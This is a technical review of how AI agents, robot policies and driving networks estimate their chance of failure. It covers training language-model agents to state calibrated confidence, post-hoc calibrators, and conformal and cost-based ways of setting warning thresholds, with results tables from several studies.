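| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability is the only way to maximize the expected score. This one, the Brier score reversed so that higher is better, is strictly proper. A reward based on absolute error, $1 - |c - Y|$, looks similar but is not proper. When $p = 0.7$, its expected value is $0.3 + 0.4c$, which is highest at $c = 1$, so the agent would learn to claim certainty.

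Hathidara applied the reward in two ways. Offline training uses recorded runs. The model writes eight responses to the same point in a recording, and training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely. These rewards also include terms for repeating the recorded action and for writing the confidence in the right format. In online training, the agent acts for itself and makes six attempts at each task. Training then favours steps that belong to successful attempts or have a higher reward than the group's average:

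$$A = (Y - \bar Y) + (r - \bar r) .$$

Every online version that rewards calibration also includes a term that affects the spread of the stated probabilities, so none of them tests the Brier reward alone. Two versions add $0.4\,c(1-c)$ to keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1. Combined with the plain Brier reward, this term moves the answer that maximizes expected reward from $p$ to $(p + 0.2)/1.4$. An agent with a 70% chance of success then does best to state 64%, and one with no chance of success does best to state 14%. The other two versions reward probabilities that differ from the agent's average confidence on the same task.

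### Results on recorded runs

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on recordings from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). AUROC here is calculated on single steps from successful and failed runs.

| Score | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
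| Token entropy, before training | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy, after training | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for step number and length | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

After training, the 10% of steps with the highest confidence succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step. But some of the improvement in AUROC, which started near 0.5, comes from the model learning to write a valid number. Hathidara counts a missing number as 0.5, and in one WebShop test the untrained model wrote a valid number only 8% of the time. On steps where the untrained model did write one, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld.

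Before training, token entropy predicted success better than stated confidence did in all three environments. After training, the model was more certain of its tokens on steps from failed runs than on steps from successful ones in TextWorld and WebShop. The WebShop result is less certain because that test contained only about 20 successful steps. In ALFWorld, average entropy fell to about a sixth of its earlier value. The reward for repeating recorded actions may have caused much of this, since it makes the model settle on one action whether or not the recorded run succeeded. An engineer who already uses token entropy for warnings would need to retest it after any such training.

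The row for step number and output length is a more serious challenge. A simple regression on these two quantities, without the stated confidence, did better than the trained confidence in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Failed runs tend to last longer, as they do in robot simulators, so a high step number is itself a sign of failure. But the trained confidence also contains information that step number and length do not. After Hathidara removed the part that these two quantities could explain, the trained confidence kept an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained confidence fell to about 0.5.

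The exact form of the reward made no clear difference on WebShop. Six forms, including absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule, gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 with overlapping margins of error. AUROC is a poor test of this choice because it ignores the scale of the stated probabilities, which is what an improper rule should distort.

### Results when the agent acts for itself

In online training on ALFWorld, the calibration error dropped from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in the four versions that rewarded calibration. The agent still succeeded in about 20% of its attempts. Most of the drop came from learning how rare success is. Failed attempts have many more steps than successful ones, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. The untrained agent stated 48% on average. Always stating 5.7% would give a calibration error of zero and a mean squared error of $0.057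 \times 0.943 = 0.054$. The trained agents' mean squared errors were between 0.044 and 0.054, little or no better than always stating 5.7%.

The extra term in the reward may explain much of the remaining error. When this term is combined with the plain Brier reward, an agent maximizes its reward by stating 18% for a step with a 5.7% chance of success. The agent trained this way stated 16% on average and had a calibration error of 0.115. The two versions with a different extra term had calibration errors of about 0.05.

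Better evidence of foresight comes from the first three steps, where the step number alone does not predict success. On those steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while an agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format reached 0.71. Among the tenth of these steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But within that tenth, higher confidence did not reliably mean a higher success rate, so a controller should treat all high values alike.

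### Predicting tasks and predicting attempts

Because the agent attempted each task several times, Hathidara could measure AUROC both between tasks and within them. AUROC between tasks measures how well the agent's average confidence on a task matches its outcomes, while AUROC within a task measures how well its confidence separates successful attempts from failed ones. In the first three steps, AUROC between tasks rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90 across the four versions, but only one version's gain was clearly larger than noise. AUROC within tasks started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66. On the few tasks that had both successes and failures before and after training, all four versions did slightly worse after training, though the declines were within the margin of error. Hathidara had chosen this measure in advance as the main test, and no version passed it.

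The agent had mostly learned to judge the task sooner. Before training, with random sampling switched off, it stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks in one check. With training, AUROC at that step rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. This happened because, when all six attempts at a task fail, stating a lower chance of success earns more reward at every step, including the first, so the agent learns to associate the task's description with failure. To learn to tell attempts at the same task apart, the agent needs tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, and where the attempts visibly differ.

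Scores for robots also distinguished easy tasks from hard ones better than they distinguished successful attempts from failed attempts at the same task. For an operator, this means the agent can warn at the outset that a task is probably too hard, but it gives little warning when an attempt at a manageable task starts to go wrong. Training did not make the early warning more useful for choosing tasks. If the operator gave the agent only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, it would succeed in about 36% of attempts using the untrained estimates and 35–36% using the trained ones.

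In TextWorld, training appeared to improve prediction within a task during the first three steps. But an agent trained only on the format did about as well there, so Hathidara does not attribute the gain to the calibration reward.

All of these results come from small models in text environments, with one training run for each online version. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.70 to 0.73 in ALFWorld, which could be due to chance. Online training in WebShop was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in under 2% of attempts.

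### Overconfidence late in a run

Larger models may not need this training if their stated confidence is already accurate. Lin and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 300 HotpotQA questions, which require looking up and combining several facts, and state its chance of answering correctly at each step. They also ran a smaller model on the same questions and two other models in ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. The table shows the gap in percentage points, and a positive gap means overconfidence.

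| Model and test | Success rate | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | +25 | +61 | above step number | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | −10 | +29 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | −12 | +42 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | +30 | +83 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

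Gemini answered more questions correctly than the smaller model, but its overall calibration error was about twice as large (0.25 compared with 0.13). All four models were badly overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late result is based on only 13 steps. Long runs mostly fail, and the models did not lower their stated chances of success enough to match. Averaging over the whole run can hide this overconfidence. For Qwen2.5-32B, fitting one correction curve to all steps cut the overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gap between stated chance of success and actual success rate separately for each stage of the run, with its sign.

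Whether stated confidence adds anything to a step counter depends on the task. Gemini's runs on HotpotQA were short and similar in length, so counting steps was useless and its stated confidence ranked the runs better. In ALFWorld, counting steps ranked runs much better than stated confidence did. Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29, so an operator who relied on it would do worse than one who ignored it.

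A step counter that predicts failure well over the whole run may still warn too late. In the ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and a fifth of the way through for Llama. At that step, each model's stated confidence in its action averaged above 84%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but at most 10% of them succeeded, because undoing the mistake had used up too many steps.

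### Fitting a calibrator to the whole run

Another way to correct stated confidence is to train a small model on records of the agent's runs, without changing the agent itself. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) summarises the token probabilities of a run in 48 numbers, including the spread within each step, the change from one step to the next, the values at the first and last steps, and the number of steps. A logistic regression turns these into a probability of success, using the same curve as Platt scaling but with a separate weight for each number. A penalty in the fitting sets many weights to zero. With so few parameters, the calibrator can learn from a few hundred runs. On factual questions, it had a lower and much steadier error than neural networks trained on 100 to 400 runs.

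The table compares it with stated confidence on factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE):

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, calibrator | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

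The comparison favours the calibrator because it was trained on labelled runs, while the agent stated its confidence without any training. On GPQA, rescaling the last step's token probabilities with a single fitted parameter was enough to cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.14. The calibrator's gain in AUROC on GPQA, from 0.61 for those probabilities to 0.71, is better evidence than a lower calibration error that the rest of the run contains useful information. On HLE, calibration became excellent, but the calibrator remained poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

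A calibrator moved to a new kind of task can also keep its ability to rank runs but lose its calibration. One trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, ranked the HLE runs as well as one trained on HLE itself (both had an AUROC of about 0.64), but its calibration error was 0.50 instead of 0.03. In a case like this, an engineer could keep the ranking but would need labelled runs from the new task to reset the probabilities. Training on seven datasets together worked better. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools, the combined calibrator had a calibration error of 0.118, compared with 0.142 for one trained on GAIA, though the GAIA-trained calibrator ranked runs better.

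Zhang and colleagues' main results come from applying their calibrator to complete runs. Used this way, it can stop a doubtful answer from reaching the user, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a file during the run. They suggest applying it to unfinished runs as well. The calibrator also needs access to token probabilities. Training like Hathidara's can reverse the meaning of token entropy, so a calibrator fitted before such training might fail afterwards.

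### When agents stop to ask

An agent needs more than a good estimate of its chance of success to decide whether to ask for help. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. Two runs can have the same chance of failure, yet asking for help can be far more useful in one of them. Lin and colleagues define the advantage of an intervention as the expected value of the result if the agent intervenes now, minus the expected value if it continues. Asking a helper who would also fail at the task has no benefit, however low the agent's confidence. Hathidara's reward trains the agent to predict what happens if it continues, so it provides only one side of this comparison.

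Deployed agents already ask questions without any explicit calculation of this kind. In February 2026, Anthropic published data on its programming agent, Claude Code, including an analysis of 500,000 interactive sessions, according to figure captions reprinted by MarketNews. On the most complex goals, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns, while people interrupted it in 7.1%, as the software vendor Cosmic reports. Both rates rose with complexity, but the agent's rose faster. People also checked less as they gained experience. New users approved every action automatically in roughly 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%, according to a summary posted on the forum of CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. Even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without interruption, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development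 but barely exist anywhere else*.

These rates show that an agent can ask often enough to matter in practice, but they are weak evidence that it can predict its own failures. An agent that asked at random in 16% of turns would produce the same figure. The reasons for stopping also suggest that many of the questions were not warnings. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* lists the most common reasons as offering a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). An agent that offers a choice between approaches may be able to carry out either one and only need to know which the user wants. To test whether the questions work as warnings, a developer could have the agent continue without an answer in a random sample of cases where it would have asked, and compare the failure rate of those runs with that of the other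 runs.

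## Setting the threshold for a warning

To set a threshold, an engineer first has to choose a unit for the false alarm rate, such as one camera image or one trip.

### From images to trips

Suppose the lane-keeping car processes six images a second, about the rate in Michelmore and colleagues' simulator, and drives safely for 20 minutes. At a false alarm rate of 1% per image, 72 of its 7,200 images exceed the threshold. Limiting false alarms to 1% of trips would require a rate of about 1 in 700,000 per image, if the score varied independently from one image to the next.

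Consecutive images look alike, so high scores tend to come in bursts. The rate per image is the same whether the 72 images form six two-second bursts or are all isolated. Engineers therefore often reduce a trip to its maximum score, since a trip includes a warning only if that score exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is set so that 1% of safe trips have a maximum above it, 1% of safe trips will include a false alarm, however the high scores cluster. This holds only for trips of similar length. With a threshold set this way on 20-minute trips, about 6% of safe two-hour drives would include a false alarm, assuming the six 20-minute stretches in each drive are independent.

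A single odd image, such as one with a flash of glare, can determine the maximum. Averaging the score over the last 12 images reduces the effect of such a spike to a twelfth but, like VLA-FAIL's running average, delays real warnings. If snow begins and the score jumps from 0 to 1, the average reaches 0.5 after six images, or about a second. With weights that fall steadily from the newest image to the oldest, it reaches 0.5 after four, but an isolated spike then counts for 15% instead of 8%. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, average the score over 50 steps with weights of this kind before taking the maximum. In tests of FIPER and several other detectors, Römer and colleagues found that using only the current step gave low accuracy, and that longer windows improved accuracy but usually delayed the warnings.

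A persistence rule warns only after several images in a row exceed the threshold. If high scores were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms from 72 per trip to about one every 140 trips. But a burst of 12 high scores would still trigger a false alarm. Requiring 13 in a row would prevent these false alarms, but it would also delay every correct warning by two seconds. Grewal and colleagues look for warnings only up to three seconds before a failure.

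The engineer should apply any smoothing or persistence rule before taking the maximum, so that the threshold fits the complete procedure. If a warning requires three consecutive scores above the threshold, this means taking the lowest of every three consecutive scores and then the highest of these minima.

### What a mistake costs

The best threshold also depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a failure follows if nobody intervenes, $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of a warning when no failure would have followed, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of silence when one would have. Both costs are measured relative to the right decision in the same situation, so right decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$ for a warning and $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ for silence. A warning is therefore cheaper when

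$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}} .$$

For example, suppose a robot carries glasses that cost $20 each. A warning makes the operator check the robot's grip, which takes $1 worth of time and always prevents a drop. A needless warning therefore costs $1. When the robot is about to drop a glass, staying silent costs $20 and warning costs $1, so $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the difference, $19. The threshold is $1/(1+19)$, or 5%.

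If the operator arrives in time to save only half the glasses, a correct warning still leaves an expected cost of $1 + 10 = 11$ dollars. $C_{\text{miss}}$ then falls to 9 dollars, and the threshold rises to 10% because a less effective warning needs a higher chance of failure to justify it.

A raw variance cannot replace $p$ in this rule because its value depends on the units. In front of the obstacle with two safe routes, the steering angle had a variance of 101 square degrees, or 0.031 square radians. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule would trigger a warning in degrees but not in radians, although the road and the policy are the same. The engineer first has to convert the variance into a probability, for example by Platt scaling. The probability must also cover the whole period in which the warning could help, because the chance of dropping the glass in the next tenth of a second may stay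 below 5% even when the grip is bad.

The rule treats every decision as the last chance to warn. If the robot can wait half a second to see whether the glass slips, waiting may be better than either warning now or never warning. How much harm a delay does depends on the job. Römer and colleagues suggest that early warnings may be worth more false alarms in surgical assistance or on an assembly line shared with people. In logistics, they argue, misplaced objects are often harmless and a person would have to check every false alarm, so slower and more reliable warnings may be better.

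### Calibrating on successful runs

Without recorded failures, an engineer cannot estimate $p$, but can still limit false alarms with a method called conformal calibration. It takes the maximum score of each of $n$ successful runs and sorts these maxima. For a false alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ per run, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest maximum, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 99$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. Some driving monitors instead fit a Gamma curve to the scores and take the threshold from its tail, but conformal calibration assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution.

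The method assumes that the new run and the 99 calibration runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. The new run's maximum is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration maximum only if it ranks 96th or higher, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Images within a run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. Ward and colleagues point out that using one maximum per run avoids this problem as long as the runs are exchangeable.

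With $n = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 11, but there are only ten maxima. No finite threshold qualifies, so never warning is the only way to guarantee the rate. Guaranteeing a 5% rate requires at least 19 successful runs, and a 1% rate requires at least 99.

Experiments on real robots often have fewer runs. FIPER had only ten for each real task, and Römer and colleagues averaged its results over target false alarm rates from 1% to 10%. With ten runs, the formula gives a finite threshold only for the 10% target. The version of FIPER with the best results used a simpler threshold that has no such guarantee at any sample size, so its false alarm rates are known only from experiments.

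Some detectors use the ordinary percentile of the maxima, without the correction for the new run. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) does this, so it calls its error level approximate. The correction makes no difference with 99 runs and a 5% target, but with ten runs and a 10% target, the ordinary percentile is the ninth smallest maximum, and a new successful run has a 2 in 11 (18%) chance of exceeding it.

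The guarantee is also an average over the sets of calibration runs the engineer might have recorded. With 19 runs and a 5% target, the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. There is a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that none of these maxima falls in the top tenth of their distribution, in which case the true false alarm rate exceeds 10%. With 99 runs, the chance that the rate exceeds 10% is only about 2.5%.

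Ward and colleagues had even fewer runs. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steers their two-armed robot as it plugs in cables in a data centre. The score is the uncertainty of a world model, a network that learns from normal runs to predict the next camera images and joint positions. They calibrated the threshold on seven normal runs, tested it on seven others, and repeated this with 32 random splits. On average, 87.9% of normal runs passed without a warning, close to the target of 85%, but the standard deviation was 17 percentage points, so a single split would have given little idea of the rate in use.

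### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold ignores the fact that some parts of a task normally produce higher scores than others. If a robot's score is usually about 1 while it approaches an object and 5 while it grasps it, a constant threshold of 6 misses an unusual score of 3 during the approach. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) therefore lets the threshold vary with time, as do Park and colleagues. In the version that Römer and colleagues describe, half of the calibration runs determine the average score $\mu(t)$ at each time $t$. For every run in the other half, the engineer calculates the largest deviation from this average,

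$$R = \max_t \frac{\lvert \eta(t) - \mu(t) \rvert}{s(t)},$$

where $\eta(t)$ is the run's score and $s(t)$ sets how wide the band around the average should be at each time. The threshold is $\mu(t) + R^{*} s(t)$, where $R^{*}$ is a high percentile of these deviations. Each run still contributes one number, so the false alarm rate applies to whole runs.

Setting a separate percentile at every step would lose this property. With a false alarm rate of 5% at each of 50 independent steps, 92% of successful runs would include a false alarm. Real scores are correlated across steps, so the figure would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%. The best version of FIPER uses the simpler threshold, which treats each step separately. Conformal thresholds are stricter and so trigger warnings later, which is why Römer and colleagues consider them more suitable for detecting failures than for predicting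 them.

A time-varying threshold also depends on runs keeping to the same schedule. If a robot picks up the objects in an unusual order, the high scores of a normal grasp can occur when the threshold is low. In such cases, FIPER raised fewer false alarms with a constant threshold.

When a monitor combines two scores, the limit on its false alarm rate depends on how it combines them. If each score has a false alarm rate of at most 5% and the monitor warns only when both are high, as FIPER does, the combined rate is also at most 5%. If it warns when either is high, as VLA-FAIL does, the combined rate can reach 10%. Calibrating each score to 2.5% would bring the limit back to 5%.

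### What the guarantee leaves out

A conformal threshold limits false alarms on successful runs like those in the calibration set, but it does not limit missed failures. A random score would meet a 5% false alarm rate but detect only about 5% of failures. In Ward and colleagues' tests, the world model's uncertainty detected 95% of the nine failed runs on average. With the same calibration, the error of a network that compresses and reconstructs its input detected 46%.

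The limit on false alarms also fails when conditions change. Ward and colleagues list changes in the environment, the operator's behaviour, hardware wear and the sensors as possible causes. Suppose the engineer calibrates the lane-keeping car at midday. In the evening, long shadows may raise the score on every trip without making the driving worse, and most safe trips could then include a warning. If a worn sensor lowers every score, the false alarm rate could stay low while misses increase.

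FIPER's 35% false alarm rate exceeds every target rate it was calibrated for, partly because Römer and colleagues calibrated it on familiar situations but also tested it on unfamiliar ones, such as blocks of a different size. They suspect that using the same runs to train and calibrate the detector also contributed. A detector usually gives lower scores to runs it was trained on, so a threshold based on those runs is too low for new ones.

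A robot given a new task may have no calibration runs that match it. Park and colleagues found that the scores of successful runs looked similar on known and new tasks, and concluded that their thresholds transfer well in practice. This evidence is useful but covers only the tasks they tested. Some systems adjust their thresholds after deployment, which can correct for gradual changes but requires new runs with known outcomes.

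### Limiting missed failures instead

An engineer who has examples of failure can calibrate the threshold on those instead. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, set thresholds for warning a driver about other road users. A model predicts where the others will move, and the system calculates how close they will come to the car. A situation counts as unsafe if the true distance, weighted so that objects in the car's path count as closer, later falls below a fixed limit. The system compares each new predicted distance with those from recorded unsafe situations and warns the driver unless the new distance is larger than nearly all of them.

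With $m$ unsafe examples, a setting of $\varepsilon$ guarantees that the system misses at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{m+1}$$

of unsafe situations. For a limit of 5%, the second term alone uses up the whole allowance when $m = 19$, so with 19 or fewer examples the system must always warn. Luo and colleagues found that about 30 were enough in practice. Estimating the miss rate of a fixed threshold with conventional statistical bounds takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$, because those bounds make a stronger promise about the particular threshold chosen.

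On recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset, the miss rate stayed below the guaranteed limit. The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Their rate was under 1% in many of the experiments, but this is the rate per situation, and a trip can include many situations. If the predicted distances were useless, the system would have to warn in about 95% of safe situations to catch 95% of the unsafe ones.

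Misses can also occur together under the guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to a driver who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company whose whole fleet could miss dangers at the same time. In two driving datasets, they found little correlation between misses, though a storm that affected every car in a city would be a harder test.

### When failures are rare

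Most warnings can be false even when a threshold achieves its specified detection and false alarm rates. Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor detects 90% of failures with a false alarm rate of 5%. The monitor gives nine correct warnings and about 50 false ones (5% of 990), so its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is about 15%. The table shows how precision changes with the number of failures when both rates stay the same.

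| Failures in 1,000 runs | Correct warnings | False warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | about 50 | 2% |

Improving the policy therefore makes its warnings less likely to be correct unless the monitor improves too. This problem is hard to see in tests with similar numbers of successes and failures. Ward and colleagues' test set had seven normal runs and nine failures. At their average detection and false-alarm rates, about 91% of warnings on that set would be correct. If the robot failed in one run out of 100 and the rates stayed the same, only about 7% would be correct.

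Warnings can be worthwhile even at a precision of 15%. For the robot that carries glasses, 59 checks at $1 each would save nine glasses worth $180 in total. But 15% is an average over all the warnings. Runs barely above the threshold may have less than the 5% chance of failure that justifies a check, and not checking them would save money. The calculation also assumes that the operator's fiftieth check is as careful as the first, which is one reason to budget the operator's attention separately.

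To reach a precision of 50% with nine correct warnings, the monitor could give at most nine false warnings in 990 successful runs, a rate of 0.9%. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful runs to guarantee this rate. The higher threshold would probably also miss some of the nine failures, which would keep the precision below 50%.

### Learning the threshold from takeovers

A human supervisor already decides when a policy has become too risky. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, in *HG-DAgger*, use these decisions to set a threshold. An expert watches a partly trained policy drive, takes over when the situation seems unsafe, steers back to safety and returns control. The policy learns from these corrections over several rounds. It consists of an ensemble that outputs steering and speed, and its "doubt" combines the variances of the two outputs among the members:

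$$d = \sqrt{v_{\text{steer}}^2 + v_{\text{speed}}^2} .$$

The system records $d$ whenever the expert takes over. The threshold is the average of the last quarter of these values, because the policy in later rounds most resembles the final one.

Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in a simulation where the car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. They started the final policy from positions close to the parked cars, including some where its doubt was below the threshold and some where it was above.

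| Starting position | Collisions | Road departures |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt below the threshold | 1 per 1,650 metres | 1 per 1,650 metres |
| Doubt above the threshold | 1 per 133 metres | 1 per 83 metres |

The starting positions came from the same narrow range of speeds, angles and distances, so the threshold did more than separate normal driving from absurd situations. Another test used the threshold to classify points on the road as free or occupied in 40 random arrangements of parked cars, and it was close to the best possible threshold on every measure. In one example arrangement, a threshold three times as high marked dangerous areas as safe, and one a third as high marked too many safe areas as dangerous.

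These results support using the threshold to map where the policy drives badly. The paper does not use it to warn a driver or hand over control, and leaves that to future work. Because the threshold is an average of the doubt recorded at takeovers, some takeovers happened at lower doubt, and a warning system would have stayed silent even though the expert had already intervened. Experts also need time to react, so the doubt recorded at a takeover may be higher than it was when the danger first became visible. Setting the threshold at a low percentile of the recorded values would give earlier warnings, but the engineer would need to check how often doubt reaches that level while the expert is content to let the policy drive.

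### Learning the threshold by trial and error

In *Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control*, Lee, Saigol and Theodorou (2018) search for the threshold in simulation. Their network imitates an expert controller, a program that repeatedly plans ahead using a model of the vehicle. The network estimates aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, using Monte Carlo dropout for the epistemic part. It returns control to the expert when its uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The abstract describes learning the policy and the threshold together, but the algorithm in the paper starts with a trained policy and searches only for the threshold.

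The search draws candidate thresholds from a Gaussian distribution and tries each one in a run with a disturbance, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. It keeps the candidates with the highest rewards, fits a new Gaussian to them and repeats. The expert is usually better than the learned policy, so rewarding success alone would lead to a threshold of zero and an immediate handover. The reward therefore also has to favour the learned policy. Lee and colleagues give one point for each step the learned policy stays in control after the disturbance, plus a bonus equal to the number of steps in the run if it succeeds.

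In a run of 100 steps with a disturbance at step 50, an immediate handover that leads to success earns about 100 points. Waiting ten steps and still succeeding earns 110, while never handing over and failing at the end earns 50. The search therefore looks for the latest handover that still lets the expert recover. The points affect the threshold as the costs do in the rule for the glasses, so a different reward would give a different threshold.

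In one task, the controller had to balance a pole on a cart whose mass suddenly changed. The learned thresholds fell between the values that led to success and those that led to failure. In a simulation of a one-fifth-scale car driving at 5 metres a second, the policy handed control to the expert in time to avoid an obstacle that had not appeared in the policy's training. Lee and colleagues graph these results but do not give an overall success rate.

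The published algorithm allows a handover only after the disturbance has appeared, so the reward does not count false alarms during ordinary driving. A threshold from this search would need a separate test on undisturbed runs. The expert is also a program that recalculates its controls at least 40 times a second, so a threshold that gives it just enough time would give a human driver too little. Even for the program, Lee and colleagues observed that uncertainty in the driving simulator rose "far later than would be ideal". A lower threshold would gain little time if the score is still normal while the obstacle is far away.

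## Testing warnings against driving failures

A threshold fitted to normal drives limits false alarms, but only drives that go wrong can show whether the warnings come in time. Most tests of this kind use simulators, where a car can leave the road hundreds of times without hurting anyone. The procedure that Grewal and colleagues followed has six steps:

1. Record the uncertainty score for every camera image, both on normal drives and on drives with failures.
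2. Discard the images taken while the car is off the road. A high score there comes too late to help.
3. Mark a window before each failure, at a lead time of one, two or three seconds.
4. Set the threshold using normal drives only.
5. Count a hit if the highest score in the window exceeds the threshold, and a miss otherwise. Cut the normal drives into similar windows and count a false alarm for each one with a score above the threshold.
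6. Repeat the count for each lead time.

Earlier studies with the same simulator used windows of 15 images, which last 2.5 seconds at six images a second but 0.75 seconds at 20. The recordings came from machines with different frame rates, so Grewal and colleagues calculated each recording's rate and measured their windows in seconds. This changed the results of the two older monitors in their comparison.

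### An early test with 28% false positives

In one of two tests of their steering networks, Michelmore and colleagues labelled 200 images by hand. They drew a straight line from the car in the direction of the predicted steering angle, about as far as the car would travel in three seconds, and called the angle unsafe if the line ended off the road. For the network that outputs a single angle, the variance under Monte Carlo dropout barely separated unsafe angles from safe ones (AUROC 0.64). For the network that chooses among 200 intervals, mutual information separated them better (AUROC 0.77).

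The gap does not show that mutual information is the better measure, because the networks differ as well as the measures. The single-angle network also drove worse, averaging two crashes per lap compared with one or none for the other. The labels are also harsh, because they are based on holding one steering angle for three seconds, while the car adjusts its steering six times a second.

In the other test, they let the networks drive until the car crashed, and compared the uncertainty at fixed times before the crash with the uncertainty during normal driving. Mutual information distinguished crashes from normal driving best at three seconds before the crash, when a threshold caught 73% of crashes and flagged 28% of normal cases. They chose the threshold on the same data, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new crashes.

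If the 28% rate held in continuous driving, the warning would be on for about 17 minutes of every hour of safe driving. High scores tend to come in bursts, so this would mean about 200 separate warnings if each burst lasted five seconds, or about 17 if each lasted a minute.

Such a high rate also makes the reported lead times hard to interpret. In the first five crashes, mutual information first passed the threshold between 3.5 and 7.5 seconds before impact. But if it exceeds the threshold during 28% of safe driving, it will often do so in the seconds before any given moment, whether or not a crash follows. The clearest peaks came between 1.2 and 5.2 seconds before the crash, but an operator can recognise a peak only once the value has started to fall. At its speed of about 15 mph, the car travels 8 metres in 1.2 seconds.

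### Ensembles against 265 simulated failures

Grewal and colleagues tested on a much larger set of 265 failures, which came from three groups of simulated drives. The first group had extreme combinations of conditions, such as snow at night. The second had milder rain, fog or snow. The third had sunny weather but a faulty steering network, such as one that was inadequately trained.

To set the threshold, they fitted a Gamma distribution to the highest score in each window of normal driving:

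$$p(s) \propto s^{\kappa-1} e^{-s/\theta},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the shape of the curve and $\theta$ its scale. The threshold is the score that a chosen share of this distribution lies below. For the ensembles they chose 99.9%, which would mean 3.6 false alarms an hour with one-second windows. Each of the three groups had only one normal drive, so this threshold relies heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. With $\kappa = \theta = 1$, for example, the threshold is 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%, however few scores of that size the normal drive contained. If very high scores are more common than the curve predicts, false alarms will be too.

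The main measure was the $F_3$ score. With $H$ hits, $M$ misses and $A$ false alarms, it equals

$$F_3 = \frac{10H}{10H + 9M + A} .$$

A miss therefore counts nine times as much as a false alarm. Grewal and colleagues justify this weighting by the serious consequences of missing a failure, but it also inflates the scores of monitors that warn too often. If one window in five precedes a failure, a monitor that warns in every window scores 71%.

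The table gives results for two ensembles, the best version of dropout and two older monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle measures how badly a network reconstructs the camera image, which indicates how unfamiliar the image is. ThirdEye uses maps of the steering network's attention. All figures are percentages, and the first four columns of figures are averages over the three lead times.

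| Monitor | Precision, extreme weather | $F_3$, extreme weather | $F_3$, mild weather | $F_3$, faulty networks | $F_3$ overall, 1 s ahead | $F_3$ overall, 3 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 42 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 96 | 80 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 100 | 84 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22 | 71 | 67 | 90 | 81 | 69 |
| SelfOracle | 72 | 92 | 76 | 57 | 89 | 61 |
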